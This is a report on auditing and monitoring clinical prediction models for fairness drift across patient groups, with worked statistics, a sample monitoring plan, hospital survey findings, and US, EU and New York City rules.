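If both groups have the same sensitivity, the expected multiplier is 1. The chance that wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, as with the martingale tests. If the auditor has to stop before wealth reaches 20, Chugg and colleagues allow one last test. The auditor draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and declares the model unfair if wealth is at least 20U.

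If the auditor uses the best stake from the start, wealth reaches 20 after about 48 pairs when the sensitivities are 70% and 45%, and after about 225 pairs when they are 80% and 70%. The test needs more pairs if the auditor has to learn the stake from the data. The smaller group limits how quickly pairs accumulate, so a hospital with 20 readmissions a year in group B would need more than two years to detect even the larger gap.

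In a very large hospital system, a test of exact equality will eventually detect a gap too small to matter. Chugg and colleagues therefore also describe a version that tests whether the gap exceeds a chosen tolerance. They tested their methods on credit, census and insurance data, and report that the methods remained reliable when retraining changed the model during the audit.

### Auditing the worst nearby population

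A measured fairness gap between groups depends partly on which people happen to be in the sample. Ehyaei and colleagues trained one model per dataset, then recalculated each model's fairness on 10,000 random samples of 1,000 records. The results varied widely, especially for home-equity credit applications, although neither the model nor the population had changed.

Their audit looks for the largest gap in any population within a chosen distance of the observed one. The bound described earlier limited how far each record could move. A more flexible version limits the average movement across all records, so some can move far if others don't move. The audit measures each record's distance to the model's decision boundary, then moves the records that widen the gap most per unit of distance until the average movement reaches the limit.

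Suppose group A has 90 readmitted patients and group B has 20. Removing the flag from one of these patients in group B widens the gap in sensitivity by 5 points, while adding a flag to one in group A widens it by 1.1 points. If the patients are equally close to the decision boundary, the audit changes flags in group B first. Three such changes would widen a gap of 25 points to 40.

In 10,000 trials on the credit data, the worst-case figure was usually larger than the gap in the full dataset, as intended. But the samples and the full dataset came from the same source, so the trials tested only sampling error. Like the simpler bound, the audit keeps each person's group and outcome fixed, so it doesn't cover changes in how common the outcome is within a group or errors in recording the outcome.

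### Many overlapping groups

Equal performance by sex and by age does not guarantee equal performance for every combination of the two, as *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) illustrates. Suppose sensitivity is 80% for young women and old men and 60% for old women and young men. With equal numbers of cases in each combination, overall sensitivity is 70% for women, men, young people and old people.

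Dividing data into finer groups can also remove an apparent disparity. In an example from the same paper, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants in 1973, but women had the higher acceptance rate in most of the departments shown. The overall and departmental results differ because some departments were more popular than others.

However, a hospital can't monitor every combination of patient characteristics. Two sexes, four age bands, five racial groups and four types of insurance make 160 groups. Testing many groups produces more false alarms, as repeated checks do, and dividing the 5% false-alarm rate among 20 tests raises the number of cases needed from 137 to 255. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false findings among all findings. With m tests, it ranks the P values from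 smallest to largest and finds the last one that is at most 0.05 · rank / m. That result and all those ranked before it count as findings.

An algorithm can also search for groups in which a model does badly. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) used decision trees to do this for models that predict death. The models had similar overall AUCs, from about 0.78 to 0.82, but differed in how much their performance varied between subgroups. The researchers then measured performance for the same subgroups in separate test data. This step is essential because a search through many small groups is likely to find some with poor results by chance.

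### Testing an audit on simulated patients

In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested an audit procedure on simulated patients, for whom they knew the true causes of every disparity. They created 16 prediction tasks and compared groups defined by 15 attributes, including race, income and insurance, and by three combinations of attributes. They measured disparity as the larger of the gaps between groups in true-positive rate and false-positive rate.

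The largest gaps had the least supporting evidence. Groups defined by race and insurance together differed by an average of 70 points, but the smallest such group had about three true cases, and Roy and colleagues had not planned a significance test for it. Age groups differed by 11 points, but the difference was not significant in any task. Roy and colleagues calculated that the smallest age group, with about 30 true cases, was large enough to detect only gaps of 33 points or more. They recommend reporting the smallest detectable gap beside every result, so that readers don't conclude there is no disparity when there is too little data to detect one.

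Their calculation is too pessimistic to use as a strict limit, because seven attributes with gaps below the calculated minimum were significant in all 16 tasks. One likely reason is that it counts only true cases, while a gap in false-positive rates can be measured on many more patients.

Roy and colleagues also tested a cumulative-sum chart of the gap between patients with commercial insurance and those with Medicaid or no insurance, using windows of 1,200 patients. In 48 runs, the model gradually began to miss true cases in the disadvantaged group. The alarm thresholds were multiples of the gap's standard deviation before the change.

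| Threshold | Changes detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Windows between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 1.5 windows | 59 | 10 |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 2.5 windows | 27 | 21 |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2.9 windows | 11 | 52 |

At the middle threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three simulated cohorts, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. The cohort with most of the missed changes had the noisiest baseline, which gave it the highest alarm threshold. Three cohorts are too few to show how common this problem is, but a threshold that suits one hospital may fail at another. About 30% of the simulated patients were in the disadvantaged group, and a chart for a smaller group would be noisier.

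Kundu and colleagues tested similar charts on mammography data by changing the share of one subgroup in each batch. This shows whether a chart responds to a new mix of patients, but not whether it responds to a decline in performance within a group.

### Missing and inferred group membership

Many records don't state the patient's group. In one of Kundu and colleagues' datasets, race is unknown for 12,177 of 217,672 images, more than the total from Asian patients. Only 19 images with suspicious or malignant findings came from American Indian or Alaska Native patients, compared with 386 from patients of unknown race. If 19 of those 386 came from American Indian or Alaska Native patients, that group's count would double. The dataset has about 11 images per participant, so the 19 images may come from only a few women.

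A hospital can calculate how much missing group data could change a model's measured sensitivity. Suppose the model flagged 9 of 20 readmitted patients known to be in group B, and 7 of 10 readmitted patients whose group is unknown. If only the three unflagged patients of unknown group belong to group B, the model's sensitivity for that group is 9/23, or 39%. If only the seven flagged ones do, it is 16/27, or 59%. Sampling error adds further uncertainty.

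Some organisations infer race from surnames and addresses, but mistakes in the inference make gaps look smaller. Suppose true sensitivity is 80% in group A and 60% in group B. If 30% of the cases labelled B are really from group A, and 5% of those labelled A are really from group B, measured sensitivity is 79% and 66%, so the 20-point gap appears as 13 points. Dividing the measured gap by 1 − 0.30 − 0.05 recovers the 20 points, but only if the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the model's mistakes. If the inference becomes less accurate as neighbourhoods change, the measured gap will narrow even if the true gap stays the same.

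### Outcomes that go unrecorded

People with less access to care have fewer tests and return visits, so their records omit more of their actual outcomes. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) treats this undertesting as a source of bias in machine learning labels. The effect on monitoring depends on which outcomes are missing. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are readmitted to any hospital, and the model flags 70 of them and 180 of the other 900.

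| | All readmissions recorded | Half recorded at random | 90% recorded if flagged, 30% if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded readmissions | 100 | 50 | 72 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 70% | 88% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 23% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 28% | 14% | 25% |

When half the readmissions are missing at random, measured sensitivity is still correct, but the model seems to overestimate risk. Recalibrating it for this group would lower the predictions and take calls away from people who need them. The figures in the last column could arise if nurses learn of returns to other hospitals when they call flagged patients. The model then looks much better than it is, because many of the readmissions it missed were never recorded. If the hospital later records 90% of readmissions among unflagged patients too, measured sensitivity will drop from 88% to 70% and may set off an alarm,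 although only the record-keeping has improved.

The telephone survey described earlier can check for this if it includes unflagged patients from every group. Chugg and colleagues' audit allows different sampling rates for different groups, so the hospital can call a larger share of a small group and correct for the unequal rates in the analysis.

### Choosing a measure

A review in *The Lancet Digital Health* identified 63 fairness metrics, many dependent on a decision threshold, in 42 publications, according to *Fairness gaps persist in clinical AI metrics*. Roy and colleagues choose between measures based on how staff use a prediction. For readmission and sepsis, they prioritize the share of cases missed, because a missed patient gets no extra care. For sepsis, they compare groups at a fixed alarm rate, since too many alarms can lead nurses to ignore real ones. For predictions of death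 in intensive care, they prioritize calibration, because doctors use the probability itself when they decide on treatment and talk to families.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting AUC, a calibration plot and a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit. At a threshold t,

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) · t / (1 − t)

For the invented hospital in the first section, with a threshold of 20%, net benefit is 25 per 1,000 patients in group A and 50 in group B. A perfect model would score 100 and 200, because readmission is twice as common in group B. Each group therefore gets a quarter of the possible benefit, even though sensitivity is 70% in one and 45% in the other. THIS Institute's *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* proposes judging fairness by this kind of measure. Net benefit shows how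 useful a model is to each group, but it can hide a large difference in the share of cases missed.

It also matters whether a hospital can rebuild the overall figure from the group figures. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) calls an effect measure collapsible if its value for a population is a weighted average of the values for its subgroups. Sensitivity has this property, with each group weighted by its share of true cases, and so does net benefit, weighted by patients. AUC does not, because it compares pairs of patients who may come from different groups. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* gives the exact formula, which can be written as

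AUC = Σ P(a | case) · P(b | non-case) · AUC(a, b), summed over all pairs of groups a and b

where AUC(a, b) is the chance that a case from group a has a higher predicted risk than a non-case from group b. At the invented hospital, the weights are:

| Case from | Non-case from | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | Group A | 74.5% |
| Group B | Group B | 1.6% |
| Group A | Group B | 7.4% |
| Group B | Group A | 16.5% |

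A model can have an AUC of 0.80 within each of two groups and still score everyone in group B too low. For example, cases from A might outrank non-cases from B 95% of the time, while cases from B outrank non-cases from A only 50% of the time. The overall AUC would then be 0.76, lower than in either group. Nurses working down a single call list would reach group B's patients too late, and separate AUCs for the two groups would not reveal the problem. In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, Wang, Hong and colleagues propose a single figure for each group that compares its patients with the wider population.

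*Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) lists the Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities) and expected calibration error as measures that, like positive predictive value, change when only the outcome rate changes. AUC and sensitivity stay fixed. Tracking both kinds of measure helps separate a change in how common readmission is from a change in how well the model detects it.

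### A monitoring plan for one model

Suppose a hospital network discharges 4,000 patients a month, and 10% of each group are readmitted within 30 days. Its readmission model starts with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% in every group. Sensitivity is the main measure, and each monitoring window is long enough to include about 137 readmissions, except in the smallest group.

| Group | Discharges per month | Readmissions per month | Window | Warning if sensitivity is below | Action if sensitivity is below |
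|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,360 | 336 | 1 month | 76% | 74% |
| B | 400 | 40 | 4 months | 75% | 72% |
| Group not recorded | 200 | 20 | 7 months | 74% | 71% |
| C | 40 | 4 | 12 months | No alarm | No alarm |

The warning limit is 1.64 standard errors below 80%, and the action limit is 2.58 standard errors below. If sensitivity in group B falls to 70% at the start of a window, the estimate for that window has a 91% chance of crossing the warning limit and a 70% chance of crossing the action limit. The result arrives about five months after the change, including the 30 days needed for the last patients' outcomes.

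Group C has too few readmissions for an alarm, so clinicians review each one the model misses, and the network publishes the model's yearly sensitivity for the group with a confidence interval. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating models before deployment, leaves groups of fewer than 30 patients out of its pass-or-fail criteria. Here 30 patients would include only about three readmissions, so the minimum should be based on the number of readmissions rather than the number of patients.

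The network also checks false-positive rates every month in the three larger groups, using the same multiples of the standard error. This brings the total to about 53 checks a year. In a year when nothing changes, the network can expect two or three false warnings and has roughly a 23% chance of a false action alarm. At the end of each of group B's windows, it reports the sensitivity gap between A and B and each group's ratio of observed to expected readmissions. The gap doesn't trigger an alarm by itself, because it can narrow when sensitivity falls in group A. If the gap widens because sensitivity has improved only in group A, the network still refers it to the committee that oversees the model.

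Within a week of a warning, analysts check the data for new codes, changes in how staff record group membership and changes in who receives a prediction. Davis, Walsh and Matheny describe a suicide-risk model for which the number of patients flagged per true case rose from a median of 19 to 136. The hospital had begun to use the model on a much broader population, but among the original patients the figure was still only 22.

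After an action alarm, the network lowers the threshold for everyone while it investigates. This finds more readmissions in every group but requires more calls. Staff telephone a random sample of flagged and unflagged patients in each group to check whether the records are missing readmissions. Analysts then test whether the mix of patients has changed or the model now does worse on the same kinds of record. Automated diagnosis can fail if the tool examines the wrong inputs. Roy and colleagues' diagnostic tool identified the cause correctly in all 144 controlled cases, but when they gave it the wrong inputs, it recognised none of 48 disparities caused by the model and reported no material disparity in 36 of them.

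The network has to test the repair by group on recent patients. In Roy and colleagues' simulations, recalibrating each group separately improved calibration in 33 of 48 runs but narrowed the gap in error rates in only 19. Setting a separate threshold for each group narrowed the gap in all 48, from an average of 51 points to 22. Separate thresholds require legal approval, though, and can't help patients whose group is unknown. Collecting more data from group B may not help either. In intensive-care data, *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) found no significant relation between the number of records added from a subgroup and the change in its AUC. If the network retrains the model, it should compare several candidate models within each group. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) measures disagreement between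 models as the largest difference in a group's AUC between any two with nearly equal overall AUCs.

Davis, Walsh and Matheny say that guidance is still needed on when a change in fairness justifies pausing a tool, so the network has to set its own rule in advance. It could pause the model if group B stays below the action limit for two windows in a row and no repair has worked. But a pause ends the calls to patients whom the model still identifies correctly, including those in group B, so pausing makes sense only if staff have a better way to choose whom to call.

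After a model update, the network restarts the monitoring windows but keeps 80% sensitivity as the baseline. If it reset the baseline to each new model's sensitivity, group B's sensitivity could fall a few percentage points with every update without ever triggering an alarm.

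## Surveys of monitoring practice and the rules that require it

The best evidence on how many US hospitals check their prediction models is the technology supplement to the American Hospital Association's annual survey. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed the supplement for the federal office that funds it. The 2024 supplement received responses from 2,253 non-federal acute care hospitals, a response rate of 51%. Of the hospitals that gave a clear answer, 71% used predictive models connected to their electronic records, up from 66% a year earlier.

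Hospitals that used such models reported what share of them they had evaluated on their own or their health system's data:

| Type of check | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | Some or few models, 2024 | Don't know, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | Not asked | 58% | 20% | 18% |

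The figures of 82% for accuracy, 74% for bias and 79% for checks after launch include hospitals that evaluated only a few of their models. The percentages seem to be based on all respondents, including those who answered "don't know". That would leave only 3% to 5% of hospitals saying that they had evaluated none of their models, so for every type of check, far more respondents were unsure than said no.

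None of these figures shows how many hospitals monitor fairness over time. The question on bias gave the example of equal false-positive rates across races or conditions but did not specify when the check took place, and the question on monitoring after launch did not mention groups. A hospital that compared racial groups once, before launch, and has since tracked only overall AUC would miss any fairness drift, yet it could truthfully answer "all models" to all three questions.

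The answers are also self-reported, usually by the chief information officer, and nobody checked them against evaluation records. Chang and colleagues weighted the responses to correct for differences in hospital size, ownership, region and other characteristics, but weighting can't correct for bias if hospitals with better oversight were more willing to respond. If hospitals that didn't respond monitored at half the rate of those that did, the true share monitoring all or most models would be about 44%, not 58%. The response rate was 58% in 2023, so some of the apparent rise in bias checks may reflect a change in who answered.

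*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* gives almost identical figures because it describes the same survey years. The American Hospital Association (2026) kept its questions about AI in this year's questionnaire.

### Hospitals with fewer resources

Evaluation is much less common at independent hospitals. The last three columns of the table below show the share of model users that checked all or most of their models in 2024.

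| Type of hospital | Uses predictive models | Accuracy | Bias | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| All others | 80% | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Uses the leading records vendor | 90% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Uses another vendor | 50% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

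Patients at small, remote hospitals are therefore less likely to be assessed by a model, but when they are, the model is less likely to have been checked locally. These hospitals also have the fewest cases for monitoring how well a model works for small patient groups.

The figures for hospital systems may be too favourable, because an evaluation on the whole system's data counts as an evaluation for every member hospital. One analysis at headquarters could lead 20 hospitals to answer "yes", including one where the model works badly.

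Checks also vary with a model's purpose. In the 2023 survey, hospitals that used models to predict inpatient risks were more likely to report local evaluation than those that used them for outpatient follow-up, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. The questionnaire lists readmission risk as an example of outpatient follow-up.

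In 2024, all but 3% of hospitals named someone responsible for evaluation. A committee or task force for predictive models was named by 66%, and department leaders by 60%. Most hospitals (74%) named more than one party, and a quarter named four. These answers don't establish that anyone looks at the results every month.

### Published accounts of oversight after launch

Published studies give a bleaker picture than the survey. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all of the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the model after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight ends as soon as the software goes live.

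That conclusion goes further than the finding. A study may not mention oversight that exists, especially if it was written to describe how a team built and tested a model. Suppose half of all deployments have formal oversight, but only one in ten of those reports it. Each study then has a 5% chance of reporting oversight, and the chance that none of 12 does is 0.95¹² = 54%. Even with perfect reporting and a random sample, finding none in 12 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 22%. The review is also about clinicians' involvement, so a deployment that data scientists monitor automatically could still count as having no oversight.

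Guidance for developers may partly explain this lack of reporting. Evans (2026) reviewed 32 frameworks for developing and evaluating decision-support systems. Nine made no recommendation about involving health professionals, and none suggested involving them in post-market surveillance. No reporting guideline required expert clinical input at any stage. A team could follow all of this guidance and have no reason to set up clinical oversight or report on it.

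Evidence on the effects of approved products is also scarce. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by December 5, 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. Most of the studies were observational, with small, homogeneous samples and few subgroup analyses. A hospital choosing a product can therefore rarely look up how well it works for a particular group of patients, although manufacturers may have tested more devices without publishing the results.

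### When drift is large enough to act on

A hospital that does monitor its models has to decide which changes matter. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, present the consensus of an expert group convened by the UK's medicines and devices regulator. They recommend considering four aspects of a change:

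- Velocity is its speed and direction. An abrupt change may appear within days or weeks, and a gradual one may take five to ten years.
- Magnitude can be a fall in AUC, a rise in calibration error, or the number of patients whose care would change.
- Cause might be a different population, a new clinical practice, a new measuring device or a change in how staff record diagnoses.
- Impact includes harm to patients, unequal effects on protected groups, and breaches of device or data-protection law.

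Their example of a breast-screening system shows why all four are useful. A software update to the mammography equipment changed the images slightly, and the system began recalling three times as many women for further tests, although nobody had altered the AI model. The change was sudden and large, and its cause was technical. The remedy was to recalibrate the decision threshold for the new software version. If the population were instead ageing gradually, closer monitoring and a recalibration at the next routine update might be enough.

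Rotalinti and colleagues want manufacturers to set warning and action thresholds in advance, but they give no numbers because the right limit depends on what the model is for. A fairly large rise in false alarms may be acceptable in a screening programme if it mainly creates extra work, while a diagnostic or triage system may need much tighter limits because even a small rise in missed cases can endanger patients. They also caution that a small change can greatly affect fairness. This is a good reason to set thresholds for each group as well as for overall performance.

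Their diagram of the process is too optimistic because it shows drift returning to zero after every intervention. In Davis and colleagues' study of veterans' hospitals, some fairness gaps kept widening despite updates. A hospital therefore needs to measure how much of a problem remains after each intervention.

### US rules on planned changes

Manufacturers normally need new FDA authorisation for a significant change to a medical device, which makes frequent retraining slow. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a manufacturer get approval for specified future changes in advance. Rotalinti and colleagues say it contains the planned modifications, the methods for validating them and a procedure for reversing an update that worsens performance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a manufacturer doesn't need to file a supplement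 for a change that follows the plan, provided the approved device remains safe and effective. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises companies to carry out the changes exactly as planned.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in final form in August 2025, explains what to put in a plan for AI software. Its recommendations are nonbinding, so they don't require manufacturers to report results by group after each update. Much therefore depends on the criteria a manufacturer writes into its plan. Suppose the plan accepts any update that keeps overall sensitivity at 80% or more, and group A has 92% of the true cases while group B has 8%. An update that raises sensitivity from 80% to 81.5% in group A and lowers it from 80% to 65% in group B gives an overall sensitivity of 80.2%, so the manufacturer could release it without a new submission.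 A separate minimum for each group would prevent this, if the test data included enough cases from group B.

The FDA has been slower to settle what manufacturers should do between updates. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on the whole life of an AI device, which covers bias, transparency and monitoring after launch. MedTech Dive reports that the head of the agency's device centre plans to issue a final version and says that training data must reflect the population a device is meant for. The FDA put the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda, for documents it will publish as resources permit. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes how the agency has also asked the public which measures, data sources and monitoring methods work in practice. This suggests that the FDA does not yet have a standard method for monitoring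 real-world performance.

Device rules also leave out many of the models hospitals use, because software for purely administrative work is generally not a medical device. In Chang and colleagues' survey, the fastest-growing uses were billing, which rose from 36% to 61% of model users in a year, and scheduling, which rose from 51% to 67%. Administrative models can still treat groups unequally, for example if a clinic double-books patients who are predicted to miss their appointments.

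Hospitals can fill some of these gaps through their contracts. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) is written for hospital leaders at a time when the US government is narrowing its requirements. It includes a checklist for auditing a product before purchase, sample contract clauses, and a reduced version of its programme for small hospitals and those that serve poorer patients. A contract could require a vendor to provide results by group after every update, though an independent hospital has less power to insist on this than a large system does.

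### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act legally requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. Rotalinti and colleagues expect most AI medical devices to count as high-risk. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use the data to check that the system still complies with the Act. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to monitor it according to the provider's instructions.

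Article 72 does not explicitly require providers to break monitoring results down by group. Other articles require them to examine their training data for possible biases and, where appropriate, to state in their instructions how the system performs for the specific groups on which it is meant to be used. A regulator could argue that a provider can't confirm continued compliance with these requirements without results by group, but the Act's wording allows a provider to argue otherwise.

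The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its original timetable applied the high-risk duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest. As of December 2026, device manufacturers do not yet have to meet these duties under either timetable, but existing device law already requires them to monitor their products after sale. Rotalinti and colleagues add that in the UK, drift that disadvantages a group may also raise problems under data-protection and equality law, even when the clinical risk is small.

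### Yearly bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen job candidates unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit results and tell candidates about the tool.

Results by group are compulsory here. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two:

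impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40% of one group and 30% of another, the second group's impact ratio is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

The impact ratio measures demographic parity, so it does not show whether the tool overlooks more of the qualified candidates in one group than in another. The auditor may also omit the ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data, which avoids publishing unreliable ratios but removes the smallest groups from the main comparison. An annual audit can also leave a new gap undiscovered for many months.

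Compliance appears to be low. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. But the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer without a report is breaking the law or exempt from it.

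A later audit of the city's enforcement gives stronger evidence. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.
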